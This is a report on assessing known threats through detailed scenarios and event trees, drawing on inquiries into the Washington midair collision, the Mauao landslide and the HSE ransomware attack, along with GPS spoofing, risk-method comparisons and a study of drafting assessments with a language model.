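Michigan Public's *'There's a serious safety issue,' investigators say following DCA midair collision* (2025) gives the NTSB's counts for the 39 months from October 2021 to December 2024. DCA handled 944,179 commercial operations in that period, and there were 15,214 close-proximity events between airliners and helicopters, or about 390 a month. In 85 of these events, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. That is about two a month, or 9 per 100,000 operations.

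Controllers in the airport's tower had described the scenario, but it was never identified in the risk assessments of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, the controllers formed a working group on helicopters. As Homendy recounts, the group proposed moving or removing the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport, and repeated the proposal in later years. Its members could not recall senior managers explaining why they had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because the term applies to movements on the ground.

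No control was specific to a helicopter on Route 4 meeting an airliner bound for runway 33. The general ones all failed in that situation:

- Three pilots from the helicopter's battalion told investigators they had assumed that the route's altitude limits kept them clear of airliners. The FAA had not designed the routes to do that.
- Controllers relied on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and undertakes to avoid it. The helicopter crew said twice that they had the airliner in sight. It was dark, and five airplanes were approaching from the south.
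- The airliner's collision-avoidance system could order its pilots to climb or descend, but its designers had suppressed those orders below 900 feet to avoid false alarms. The crew heard only "Traffic, traffic", about 20 seconds before the collision, and their training told them not to manoeuvre on that alone.
- The tower could assign a separate controller to helicopters. It had enough staff to do so that night, but one controller was handling both kinds of traffic.

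There was no test date either. An FAA order required an annual review of each helicopter route chart, but the agency could not produce a record of any review for the Washington area. A paper review is a weak test, but it would have given someone a reason to compare the route with the approach to the runway. The tower had also dropped a related check in 2023, when it stopped requiring supervisors to log when and why they combined the two controllers' positions.

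Regional FAA directors were officially responsible for the annual review, but nobody was responsible for the collision scenario. The controllers' working group was informal and had no written mandate. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had called for a way to exchange information with helicopter operators around Washington, but the airport still had no formal process for it. Many operators did not know that their helicopters were setting off alarms in airliners. The Army did not collect flight data that would have shown its pilots regularly exceeding the route's altitude limit.

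The FAA had no standard definition of "too close", so it could not have set a number of close encounters that would reopen the assessment. The NTSB has since recommended an objective definition and a public database of such encounters.

### Reviewing close encounters one at a time

Gizmodo reported that investigators said at the NTSB's January 2026 hearing that the near-collisions had been reviewed case by case. The written analysis that Homendy presented only partly supports this. It describes reviews done "in isolation", but this means that one organisation reviewed an event without the other organisations involved. For instance, FAA quality staff did not bring in the airlines or helicopter operators.

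The analysis does describe a process that would tend to treat events one at a time. Between June 2022 and May 2025, FAA software flagged 874 events around the airport as possible risks. Staff reviewed these reports, mainly to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none as a near midair collision. A regional FAA manager acknowledged that reviewers differed in what they considered a possible collision and did not normally search for voluntary reports. The FAA did not routinely use its data to measure how often helicopters and airliners came close at busy airports.

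If reviewers did work this way, they could have judged each case correctly and still missed a recurring threat. When a helicopter pilot had the airliner in sight and had permission to keep clear of it, both crews had followed the rules, and a reviewer could reasonably close the file. Reviewers would have closed hundreds of files without anyone asking why so many came from the same few places.

An overall rate can hide the same scenario. The average of nine serious encounters per 100,000 operations includes flights that never went near a helicopter. Suppose that 1% of operations used the approach above Route 4 while a helicopter was there, and that a tenth of the 85 serious encounters happened during those operations. Both shares are invented, but they would give a rate of 90 per 100,000 for those operations, ten times the airport's average.

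An assessor can avoid both errors by grouping events that share a place and a sequence, then counting each group. Investigators did this after the collision when they mapped encounters between airplanes and helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 from January 2018 to February 2025, including 4,067 at 1,000 feet or less. The map showed several clusters, one at the collision site and others under the approaches to runways 1 and 19. An assessor with that map in 2024 would have had at least three scenarios to write. The FAA had the data but had not used it to track close encounters.

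### The Mauao landslide

On 22 January 2026, a slope of Mauao, a coastal mountain in New Zealand, collapsed onto a holiday park and killed six people. Tauranga City Council owns and operates the park (Tauranga City Council, 2026). The council commissioned a review from Paul Davison, a retired High Court judge, and has accepted his findings. Davison concluded that the hazard was known but never addressed, and he blamed a system rather than one person, according to Science Media Centre's *Mt Maunganui landslide review finds system failure*.

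Connell, a law lecturer at the University of Otago, sets out Davison's findings. Consultants had warned the council about landslides at the park since at least 1999, and several had identified the part of the mountain that eventually fell. The council therefore had something close to a written scenario, but it lacked a Trigger Action Response Plan, which states in advance which measurements or sightings require which action, such as evacuation.

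Such a plan would have had plenty of information to use. Tauranga City Council's *External review into Mount Maunganui Beachside Holiday Park landslide* reports 199.3 mm of rain on 21 January and 96.1 mm on 22 January, and counts 42 landslides on the mountain. Before the fatal landslide, there were smaller slips at the same site, and muddy water flowed from the foot of the slope. According to Connell's summary, Davison concluded that the campsite would probably have been empty if a plan had been in place. The government, the coroner, the police and the workplace safety regulator have each opened an inquiry, so this account may change.

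Connell compares the landslide with the 2019 eruption of Whakaari (White Island), which killed 22 of the 47 tourists and guides on the volcano. The same regulator had arranged for safety audits that treated the tours as ordinary trekking and mountaineering. An operator could pass such an audit without anyone asking what would happen to the visitors if the volcano erupted.

### The attack on Ireland's health service

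Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) runs the country's public health services, including 54 acute hospitals. Early on 14 May 2021, criminals used the Conti ransomware to encrypt its systems. The HSE switched off all its computers to contain the attack, and staff went back to pen and paper. Recovery took more than four months, even though the attackers released a working decryption key within a week. The HSE's board commissioned the consultancy PwC to investigate, and most of what is publicly known about the HSE's preparations comes from PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021).

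The HSE's risk register had listed cybersecurity as a "High" risk since early 2019. When the attack came, the risk was rated 16, based on a likelihood of 4 ("likely", a 75% probability) and an impact of "Major". Managers reviewed the register every quarter, and in September 2020 a board committee discussed the cyber risk and received a revised plan. The actions completed before the attack made no material difference to the risk, and others were not due until after it.

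This rating was high enough to show the board that something serious was likely, but the HSE had done little to work out what that would be. PwC found limited evidence that the HSE developed scenarios from the risks on its register. In its crisis plans, the HSE prepared for storms, epidemics, serious accidents and terrorism, and assumed that the computers would keep working throughout.

The other four questions have similar answers. The HSE relied on a single antivirus product, which nobody monitored effectively, and the first computer infected had gone more than a year without an update to its virus definitions. The national network had few internal boundaries, so the attackers could move between hospitals, much as in the imaginary attack described earlier. PwC found no evidence that anyone had audited whether hospitals and other services could keep working through a disruption. No single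 senior person was responsible for cybersecurity, and only about 15 staff worked on it, including two students.

Neither the quarterly review nor the attack itself acted as a trigger. One hospital noticed malicious activity on 10 May. Another sent alerts to the HSE on 12 May. On 13 May, the antivirus supplier emailed the HSE's security team about threats its software had detected but not dealt with. None of this led the HSE to open an incident investigation. The Department of Health and the hospital that had sent the alerts did act, and on 13 May they prevented attacks on their own networks. A rule requiring an emergency investigation after two such alerts in a week would have applied on 12 May, two days before the encryption began.

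### Hindsight

All three cases come from inquiries, which start with a disaster and work backwards. Large organisations receive many warnings, and most are not followed by a disaster. An investigator who already knows which slope collapsed or which route was fatal can find the documents that mention it and overlook the hundreds that mention something else.

Three cases can prove little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an organisation has 100 known threats, of which 60 fail at least one of the five questions, and three of the 100 end in disaster. Even if failing a question had no bearing on the chance of disaster, all three disasters would come from those 60 about one time in five (60/100 × 59/99 × 58/98 = 0.21). The cases here are even weaker evidence because they were chosen to illustrate the questions.

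The same doubt applies to claims that a disaster was avoidable. Homendy called the collision "100% preventable", but it is easier to be that certain afterwards. The count of 85 serious encounters does not show that Washington was more dangerous than other airports, because airports were difficult to compare without a standard measure. For Mauao, it would matter how many other slopes the consultants had warned about, because a council with fifty such warnings could not treat each one as urgent.

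Some of the evidence, however, does not depend on knowing the outcome. The controllers picked out the same stretch of Route 4 more than a decade before the collision. Anyone could have calculated the 75-foot gap beforehand from the route's altitude limit and the angle of the approach. That gap would have been too small whether or not an accident followed. The HSE had put the probability at 75%.

The case for the five questions therefore rests mainly on reasoning about how controls work, and the disasters serve as illustrations. Assessors can reduce the problem in their own work by asking the questions about threats that have never caused a disaster and, for threats that have, by using only documents dated before the event.

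### Organisations that knew and did not act

A second objection is that these organisations did not need a better description of the danger. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes the FAA's failure to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a midair collision in the probable cause, and mentions risks "that were known to management" in the contributing factors. Tauranga's council had its consultants' reports. At the HSE, cybersecurity weaknesses had persisted for years with little progress.

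This is largely right about Washington and Mauao, where people had described the specific danger and had either suggested what to do or could easily have done so. The fix in Washington was also feasible, since the FAA removed the disputed stretch of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the collision and three days after the NTSB's urgent recommendations. Writing the scenario out again in 2024 would probably not have led the FAA to remove it.

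The objection is less convincing for the HSE because, although its board had a high rating for the risk, PwC found that nobody had fully explained to the board how serious the exposure was. A scenario in which every hospital loses its records for weeks might have changed the board's priorities. But it would not have provided the money or the staff, and the interim chief information officer had little authority over the hospitals on the network.

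Information alone is sometimes enough to prompt a change. One helicopter operator in Washington changed its procedures when it learned that its aircraft had been setting off collision alarms in airliners. This is only one example, and the operator could make the change without anyone's permission.

Three of the five questions, those about the test, the owner and the trigger, concern action more than knowledge. A rule for refusals can strengthen them. If a manager turns down a control that staff have proposed for a known threat, the manager should sign a statement that accepts the risk, gives the reason and sets a date to review it. Under such a rule, someone at the FAA would have had to sign a statement accepting a 75-foot gap, and the fact that "hotspot" is a term for ground movements would have been a weak reason for doing so. A manager could still sign and do nothing, but the decision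 would be recorded with a name and a date, so a regulator or a board could challenge it before an accident.

### Which threats deserve a scenario

Few organisations could write a scenario for every threat that fails a question. The effort is justified only when a threat has recurred, could cause unacceptable harm, and would get past the existing general controls.

Near misses count towards recurrence. If they didn't, the threat at Washington would not have qualified until after the collision. A threat that has never occurred anywhere may still be serious, but it belongs under general preparation or a separate search for new dangers.

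Before they see the list, senior managers should define precisely what harm is unacceptable, such as any death or more than a day without patient records. If they do so afterwards, they may be tempted to set the limit just high enough to exclude threats that would be expensive to fix.

To check the last condition, assessors can take a real event and ask which of the general controls would have prevented an accident if luck had not. In Washington, they could have taken one of the 85 serious encounters and asked what would have happened if the helicopter pilot had been looking at the wrong airplane. If nobody can name a control that would have worked, the assessors should assume that there is none.

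The three invented hospital threats from the start of this report illustrate how the rule sorts threats within a category, assuming that all three have happened before and that managers have set the limit at one day without the patient record. Malware on a single ward makes the record unavailable for half a day, so it stays under the general entry for cyber attack. Ransomware that reaches the backups makes it unavailable for twenty days and gets past every listed control, so it needs a scenario. The attack on the software supplier makes it unavailable for two days, so it needs a scenario unless the hospital has a tested copy of the record that it can use while the supplier is offline, in which case a general control is enough.

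The number of threats that qualify also depends on how finely the assessors divide them. If the rule produces a hundred scenarios, they have probably divided the threats too finely or set the limit for harm too low. Threats that do not qualify should stay on the list, each with a note of what would prompt a reassessment, because a change of supplier, route or season can remove the control that made a scenario unnecessary.

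## Building a scenario and estimating its risk

After choosing which known threats deserve a scenario, the assessors have to describe each scenario in enough detail for colleagues to check it, then estimate how often it would end in harm. A scenario has six parts, which the table shows for the ransomware attack on the imaginary hospital.

| Part | What the assessor writes | The hospital's entry |
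|---|---|---|
| Source | Who or what causes the harm, and with what abilities | A criminal group that buys stolen passwords and wants a ransom |
| Starting event | The first event that someone could count | An outsider logs in to the scanner firm's account |
| Path | The steps in order, at named places | Scanner network, record servers, backups |
| Controls | What could stop each step, its condition and what it depends on | Log monitoring (weekdays only), backups (on the same network), paper procedure (never tested at night) |
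| Harm | Who gets hurt, how, and how long the danger lasts | Patients treated for twenty days without allergy lists or test results |
| Assumptions | Facts that would change the estimate if they were wrong | Neighbouring hospitals accept ambulances, and the scanner firm keeps its remote access |

A login is a better starting event than the theft of a supplier's password, because the hospital's access logs record every login but nobody there knows how often criminals steal these passwords. The scenario should end with the effect on patients, because an encrypted server does little harm on a day when staff can work without it.

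It helps to phrase each control as a yes-or-no question about what happens during the attack, such as "Does anyone notice the intruder before the malware spreads?" The assessor should also record what the control depends on, such as a password, a power supply or one particular employee. Without these notes, it is hard to see that two controls would fail together. Each assumption needs a date and the name of someone who can confirm it.

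### How much detail to include

Two sequences belong in the same scenario only if the same controls and the same response cover both. A gang buying the scanner firm's password and a gang guessing it can be treated as one scenario, because a second proof of identity would stop either one and the wards would respond in the same way. A gang emailing a malicious attachment to a nurse is a separate scenario, because a second proof of identity on the scanner firm's account would not stop it.

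Two sequences can also differ in the response they require. If the intruders copy patient records without encrypting anything, they may get past the same controls, but the hospital then has to warn patients and regulators, and staff don't have to work on paper.

This rule also limits the number of scenarios. A different gang, ransom size or make of scanner doesn't change the controls or the response, so it doesn't justify a separate scenario. Assessors can't apply the rule until they know which controls exist, so they should draft rough scenarios first and then merge or split them. They will also need to review the scenarios when controls change. If the hospital introduced a single secure gateway for all suppliers, a dozen separate supplier scenarios might become one.

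### The event tree

An event tree starts from a single event and splits at each control, with one branch for success and one for failure. Suppose that ten similar hospitals have recorded 25 intrusions of this kind over five years. That is 0.5 intrusions per hospital per year. Suppose also that:

- staff fail to detect 0.3 of intrusions before they spread;
- the backups are unusable in 0.4 of the intrusions that spread;
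- the wards have no working paper fallback in 0.5 of the cases in which the backups are unusable.

All of these figures are invented. Multiplying along the worst branch gives its frequency:

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.03 a year

This is about once in 33 years, or a 26% chance of at least one such event in ten years (1 − e^(−0.3)). The other branches use the same numbers:

| Outcome | Calculation | Times a year |
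|---|---|---|
| Staff stop the intrusion before it spreads | 0.5 × 0.7 | 0.35 |
| It spreads, but the backups are usable | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.09 |
| The backups are unusable, but the paper fallback works | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.03 |
| The backups are unusable and there is no working fallback | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.03 |

The figures for the four outcomes add up to the original 0.5, which is a check on the arithmetic. Each row also needs its own estimate of harm, since the outcomes in the second and third rows would also harm the hospital.

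Each probability in the tree applies only to cases that have reached that point. The 0.4 is the chance that the backups are unusable *given that* an intruder has already spread through the network. Assessors often have a different number, such as how often the backups fail on an ordinary day, and the two can differ greatly.

### When controls share a cause of failure

Suppose that the 0.4 came from 20 test restorations, of which eight failed. Nobody was trying to delete the backups during those tests. The assessors then learn that one administrator account can reach both the network and the backups. An intruder who has spread undetected has probably taken over that account, and can use it to destroy the backups as well. They raise the 0.4 to 0.9:

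0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.0675 a year

The revised estimate puts the worst outcome at about once in 15 years, more than twice as often as before, and raises the chance of at least one in ten years from 26% to 49%. The increase corrects an error in the first estimate, which treated the network and the backups as two obstacles even though an intruder with the right password faced only one. The backup equipment is no worse than before.

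The paper fallback may share the same weakness. If the blank forms, patient lists and telephone numbers are stored on the network, an attack that makes the fallback necessary also removes much of what staff need to use it. Raising the last probability from 0.5 to 0.8 to account for this would bring the result to 0.108 a year, more than three times the original figure.

Shared causes matter most when the individual controls are good. Suppose that two controls each fail once in 100 times. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times. Reliability engineers often use a "beta factor" for the fraction of each control's failures that comes from a shared cause. If that fraction is a tenth, the chance that both fail is

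(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

which is eleven times the independent figure. Improving either control on its own would then achieve little unless the improvement also dealt with the shared cause. To find such causes, assessors can go through the notes on what each control depends on and look for any account, supplier, building or person that appears twice.

### Ranges instead of single values

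Reporting a single figure such as 0.03 overstates what the hospital knows. With eight failures in 20 tests, a standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 19% to 64%, and that range doesn't account for uncertainty about whether the tests resembled an attack. Assessors should give a low and a high value for each number and say where each came from.

Suppose that the assessors think each of the four original figures could be too high or too low by a factor of two:

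| Quantity | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions a year | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Undetected before spreading | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Backups unusable | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| No working paper fallback | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Multiplying all the low values gives 0.002 a year, and multiplying all the high ones gives 0.48. This range is too wide to be much use, and it assumes that the assessors erred in the same direction four times. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out. On a logarithmic scale, independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so four factors of two give a factor of 2^√4, or 4. The combined range is then 0.0075 to 0.12 a year, or roughly once in 130 years to once in eight. This is an approximation, partly because no probability can exceed 1. A computer simulation that draws thousands of random values from each range and multiplies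 them can give a better estimate.

A range this wide can still be enough to make a decision. If the board will tolerate such an outage no more than once in 200 years (0.005 a year), even the low end of the range exceeds that limit, so the hospital can stop refining the estimate and start work on the controls. More research is worthwhile when the limit falls inside the range.

The tree itself can contain mistakes that the ranges don't show. The corrected figure of 0.0675 is well within the original range, so the assessors would not have known from the numbers to ask about the administrator account.

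### Estimating the harm

The best evidence about harm comes from organisations that have already experienced the event. On 13 October 2021, a ransomware attack locked every computer at Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, a 546-bed Israeli hospital. *When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) compares the eight weeks after the attack with the same period in 2019, before the Covid-19 pandemic.

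| Weekly average | 2019 | After the attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department visits | 2,480 | 2,084 | −16% |
| Operations | 243 | 143 | −41% |
| Outpatient imaging | 2,526 | 2,014 | −20% |
| Share of beds occupied | 83% | 64% | −19 points |
| Heart catheterisations | 26.9 | 27.6 | Not significant |

Over eight weeks, the drop in operations comes to about 800. Births and outpatient visits did not fall significantly. Managers caused part of the decline on purpose, by postponing non-urgent surgery and asking ambulance crews to take mild and moderate injuries elsewhere. The researchers collected no medical information about individual patients, so the figures measure lost activity but not how many people were harmed.

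The details are as useful to a scenario writer as the totals. Staff did not know which patients were on their wards or who had appointments. With no record of blood types, doctors kept transfusions to a minimum. They photographed scans with their phones so that radiologists could read them. Staff had a full set of replacement forms within two or three days, but the printer network was down, so they had to connect laptops directly to printers. This problem is relevant to any hospital that plans to fall back on printed forms.

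Abbou and colleagues also report that the laboratory system came back in the first week after the attack, the imaging archive in the second, and the patient record only in the fourth. The patient record took that long, even though its contents had survived in backups, because the hospital built a completely new network before restoring anything. An assessor who assumed that usable backups meant a two-day outage would have badly underestimated the outcome in the second row of the event tree, which happens three times as often as the worst one.

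The imaginary hospital's twenty days are not pessimistic, because recovery from other attacks took longer. In September 2020, criminals who had meant to attack the university hit University Hospital Düsseldorf instead, and called off the attack a day later. The hospital still needed four weeks to return to normal capacity, according to *Simulating the overload of medical processes due to system failures* (Willing, Ebbers and colleagues, 2025). Ireland's health service took over four months to recover, even with a working decryption key.

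Willing and colleagues simulated how an outage delays treatment. They modelled the trauma room at University Hospital Münster as 26 tasks, each needing certain staff and equipment for a certain time, and based the times on real patients' records. They then ran twelve simulated patients through the model with the CT scanner out of action. An outage of 30 minutes lengthened treatment by less than 10%. After 120 minutes the process was 47% less efficient, and after 230 minutes treatment took up to 128% longer. Treatment normally took 69 minutes on average, so a 128% increase would bring it to about 158 minutes.

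The delay grew slowly for the first 50 minutes or so and then by about 0.6% for each further minute. A hospital could use such a curve to decide when to start sending trauma patients elsewhere. The exact figures come from one trauma room and a handful of simulated patients, and the researchers inferred harm from the delay rather than measuring harm directly. They acknowledge that a simulation can't replace practical experience.

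Sending patients elsewhere is possible only if neighbouring hospitals are working, so the scenario should list that assumption separately. Hospitals near Hillel Yaffe were working, but the attack in Ireland affected hospitals across the country at once.

### Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

Airlines have had to assess interference with satellite navigation, a known threat whose frequency changed suddenly. Aircraft use signals from GPS and similar satellite systems to find their position and set their clocks. These signals are very weak when they arrive. Jamming drowns them out with radio noise, while spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals that give a false position or time.

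None of this was new when the sharp rise began in 2023. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), to which 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials contributed, describes the weaknesses as known to experts "for a decade or more". GAO, the US federal audit office, describes earlier incidents in the United States in its article *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*. In 2012, a passing truck driver accidentally disrupted GPS at Newark's airport. In 2022 there was jamming at Denver, and spoofing around Dallas delayed more than 230 departures.

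The scale of the spoofing changed. The Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA's *Цифрова пастка*, citing the Telegraph, gives the number of flights spoofed on 1 August of each year: 27 in 2023, 1,394 in 2024, 806 in 2025 and 1,444 in 2026. Most of the interference comes from armed forces defending themselves against drones and missiles, but it also affects civil aircraft. An airline that based its starting frequency on the years before 2023 could have been wrong by a factor of 50, far more than the factor of two in the hospital example. When the source of a threat is a war, the assessor should record the political situation as an assumption and re-estimate when it changes.

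Counts also depend on definitions. OPSGROUP reported that spoofing rose from 300 flights a day in early 2024 to 1,500 that summer. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the association of air traffic control providers, attributes a figure of more than 3,000 incidents a day to OPSGROUP, but that figure combines spoofing and jamming. Counts based on pilot reports differ too. According to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026), jamming probably disrupted around fifty aircraft over the country for twenty minutes in November 2026, but only seven aircraft bound for Amsterdam Schiphol reported it. All seven landed safely using other systems.

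Airlines' trade body IATA has published the fullest public breakdown of the threat. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2024) divides it as follows:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Flying near areas with interference |
| Threats | Jamming, spoofing, solar storms, reflected signals |
| Top event (the moment of lost control) | Degraded communication, navigation and surveillance |
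| Consequences | Flying into the ground, mid-air collision, running off the runway |
| Preventive controls | For example, checking notices about interference and planning routes that don't need satellites |
| Recovery controls | For example, checking the position against radio beacons or with air traffic control |

The Aviation Administration of Kazakhstan, the country's regulator, applies the same model to safety issue "SI-64" in *Mitigation of Consequences of Failures in GPS / GNSS* (2026) and adds local data. Reports of lost or degraded signals rose from 0.77 per 10,000 flights in 2023 to 15.32 in 2025, though some of this increase may come from crews reporting more often.

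These assessments are much more specific than a register entry such as "GPS failure", but they aren't yet scenarios. IATA tells each airline to build its own model, since the effects depend on the aircraft and the route. Someone also has to match each control to a step, as IATA's list of preventive controls shows. Four of its eight controls for airlines, such as writing up the fault and reporting it to the authorities, take place after the flight. They may protect later flights, but they can't interrupt the sequence during the flight itself.

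Jamming and spoofing need separate scenarios under the rule for detail. Aircraft systems generally detect jamming and often alert the crew, who can switch to other instruments. CANSO notes that current systems do not automatically detect spoofing or give a specific alert for it. Any control that starts with the crew noticing a warning therefore works much better against jamming than against spoofing.

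In one possible spoofing scenario, an airliner passes near a conflict zone and its receiver accepts a false position. The crew leave the area and assume the problem is over, but the receiver may take more than half an hour to recover, as IATA found in a significant number of cases, or may look normal while it still holds false data. The crew then descend at night towards an airport among mountains, on a slightly wrong course. The last control is the ground proximity warning to pull up.

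That warning also uses the satellite position. OPSGROUP found that the warning does not work correctly after spoofing, even once the real signal returns, and called this its greatest safety concern. Crews have received so many false alarms that they may ignore a real one. Spoofing can therefore put the aircraft in the wrong place and disable the warning meant to catch that error, much as one administrator account gave access to both the hospital's network and its backups. An assessor who multiplied the usual chance of a navigation error by the usual chance of a failed warning would underestimate the risk, because spoofing can cause both.

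Regulators can also identify a category of threat without going on to assess its risk. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026) reported that the FAA had identified jamming and spoofing as threats but had not completed the risk and mitigation assessments needed to address them. FAA officials told the auditors that they also lacked the tools to detect interference as it happened, and cited budget constraints.

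### Choosing a method

IATA's model is structured like a bow-tie diagram, with causes on the left, the loss of control in the middle and consequences on the right. Controls sit on the lines between them. A bow-tie suits a threat with several causes and several outcomes, and pilots or nurses can read one without training. But drawing the controls in rows can make them look independent, and the diagram doesn't produce a frequency. An assessor who needs a frequency can turn a single route through the bow-tie into an event tree.

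A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is better when the team doesn't yet know how things might go wrong. It comes from the chemical industry. The team divides a process into sections, states what each section should do, and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each of these intentions. For example, a team at a water utility could apply "more" to the chlorine dose, then ask what could cause an overdose, who would notice and what would happen to customers. The work is slow, and a team that considers one deviation at a time can miss combinations of them.

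Attack trees model threats from intelligent opponents. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below it are ways to reach it. If the attacker needs only one of several branches, the effort required is that of the easiest, and if the attacker needs all of them, it is their sum. Suppose the goal is to destroy both a record and its backups, and taking over each administrator account takes three days. The attack takes six days if the record and backups have separate accounts, but three if they share one. Attack trees also help assessors remember that a capable attacker who finds one branch blocked will move to the next easiest, so past frequencies may not hold after a control changes.

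Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to analyse accidents that can happen without any component failing. Analysts define the losses they want to avoid and draw the system as controllers that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or too late. They then look for reasons why a controller might act in these unsafe ways.

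CANSO describes an incident that shows what STPA adds. In April 2024, in clear weather, an airliner cleared to land received a ground proximity warning at 1,800 feet. The crew broke off the landing and climbed to 6,500 feet without clearance, although the published procedure stopped at 2,000 feet. Luckily, no aircraft was above them. Climbing is the right response to a real warning, but here it took the airliner through airspace where the controller did not expect it. An analyst listing component failures might stop at the false position, whereas one using STPA would also ask when a climb is unsafe and how the controller would learn of it in time.

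### Does multiplying probabilities suit complex systems?

Leveson and other critics think that multiplying step probabilities is often the wrong way to analyse software-heavy systems. An event tree assumes a chain in which controls either work or fail. But many accidents in these systems happen when components all do what their designers specified and interact badly, so there is no failure rate to put in the tree. Software also doesn't wear out at a steady rate, since the same input produces the same error every time. STPA therefore gives no probabilities. Critics also worry that managers who see a precise probability will decide that an unlikely accident needs no attention.

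Defenders of probabilistic analysis reply that analysts can keep the calculation and account for dependence by using the right conditional probabilities, as in the change from 0.4 to 0.9. Nuclear engineers have modelled shared causes for decades. Defenders can also point out that an organisation with limited money has to compare risks somehow. If it refuses to estimate likelihood openly, someone will still make a judgement that nobody can check.

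The defenders are right about the arithmetic, but it works only for dependencies that someone has found. The hospital's calculation was wrong until the assessors learned about the shared account, and they could not have discovered it from the calculation. It therefore makes sense to look for interactions first, with STPA or a similar method, and then use an event tree for the parts of the scenario that are a series of controls that can work or fail. The result is more reliable for comparing two versions of the same tree than as a forecast. The hospital can be fairly confident that the shared account roughly doubles its risk, but much less confident that the risk is 0.0675 a year. Where the harm comes mainly from bad interactions between parts that each work, it is more honest to describe the scenario without giving a frequency.

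### Planning for more than one worst case

Even a good scenario can cause problems if it is the only one assessed. The UK's national risk assessment used influenza as its "reasonable worst case" for a pandemic. In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised the reliance on a single scenario and the focus on coping with a disease's effects at the expense of preventing its spread. The 2011 influenza strategy was based on the assumption that trying to stop the virus would be a waste of effort. When a coronavirus arrived instead, the government had no developed plans for mass testing, tracing or quarantine.

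The Inquiry recommended that governments assess a wider range of scenarios, including prevention and how risks combine. Engineers had reached a similar view. In 2021 the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review how it assessed national risks, and the Academy's *Building resilience* sets out the lessons. One of its seven principles is to consider a range of scenarios, because different scenarios can show that an organisation needs different kinds of response.

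A single worst case gives planners a definite number of beds or masks to provide and makes it easier to compare risks. But it can also lead them to believe that a plan for the worst will cover everything milder, which is true only if the milder events need less of the same response. Measures that planners had ruled out for influenza were central to controlling Covid-19, so the two diseases needed separate scenarios under the rule for detail.

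A few scenarios can cover a wide range of conditions. One of the Royal Academy of Engineering's case studies describes how Britain's electricity system operator plans with four scenarios that vary the speed of decarbonisation and the amount of social change. The imaginary hospital could vary how long the record is unavailable and whether neighbouring hospitals are affected. A two-day outage that spares the neighbouring hospitals mainly tests the paper forms. A four-week outage tests whether staff can keep going and how the hospital catches up on postponed operations. Even a short outage leaves ambulances with nowhere else to go if it affects the whole region. A plan based only on the hospital's own twenty-day outage could miss this problem.

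The academy also advises decision-makers to focus more on impact and preparedness than on likelihood. This is sensible when they choose which emergencies to rehearse, because likelihoods at national level are very uncertain. But a hospital choosing between two preventive controls still needs some estimate of how much each would reduce the risk.

### Drafting with a language model

Writing several scenarios takes specialists' time, and many organisations don't have these specialists. Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, tested whether a language model could help assess cybersecurity risks in a project developing autonomous forestry machines. They ran Llama 2, a small model from Meta, on local computers to keep confidential data in-house, and let it search 33 documents, including a risk assessment from the railway industry.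 Twelve safety and security experts each tried it for 10 to 15 minutes and judged a complete assessment it had generated.

Five of the twelve experts found parts of the assessment too generic. Its attack tree, for instance, referred to "unauthorised users" without identifying a particular attacker. Eight thought parts were inaccurate, and the risk scores seemed arbitrary. None considered the document trustworthy, yet six found it useful and relevant, and ten would use the tool in their work. One pointed out that a generic list can catch obvious risks that specialists overlook.

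Llama 2 was already old when the study appeared, and models available in 2026 are far more capable, so we can infer little about current tools from the error rate. Another limitation is that all but one of the experts worked for the same company. The complaint about generic content may still apply to newer models. Even an excellent model can't take into account that one administrator login reaches the hospital's backups unless someone supplies that fact. Without such facts, it will tend to produce something close to a high-level assessment in the format of a scenario.

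Nine experts saw value in having the model criticise an assessment people had already written, which seems the safer use. Staff who know the site can write the path and the controls, then ask the model which steps, shared dependencies or kinds of harm they have missed. They can check each suggestion against the system and discard those that don't apply. The probabilities should come from logs, tests and comparable organisations, with a named person responsible for each figure.

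## Turning scenarios into controls, tests and reports

With a finished scenario and an estimate, the imaginary hospital can decide which control to pay for. The assessors' corrected estimate for the worst outcome is 0.108 times a year (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8), or about once in nine years. A new control would lower one of those four numbers. Suppose that the hospital has these options, with invented effects and costs:

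| Control | Number it lowers | Worst outcome, times a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second proof of identity on the scanner firm's account | Intrusions, 0.5 to 0.1 | 0.0216 | £20,000 |
| Staff to watch the access logs at weekends | Undetected, 0.3 to 0.15 | 0.054 | £150,000 |
| Backups off the network, with their own account | Backups unusable, 0.9 to 0.2 | 0.024 | £60,000 |
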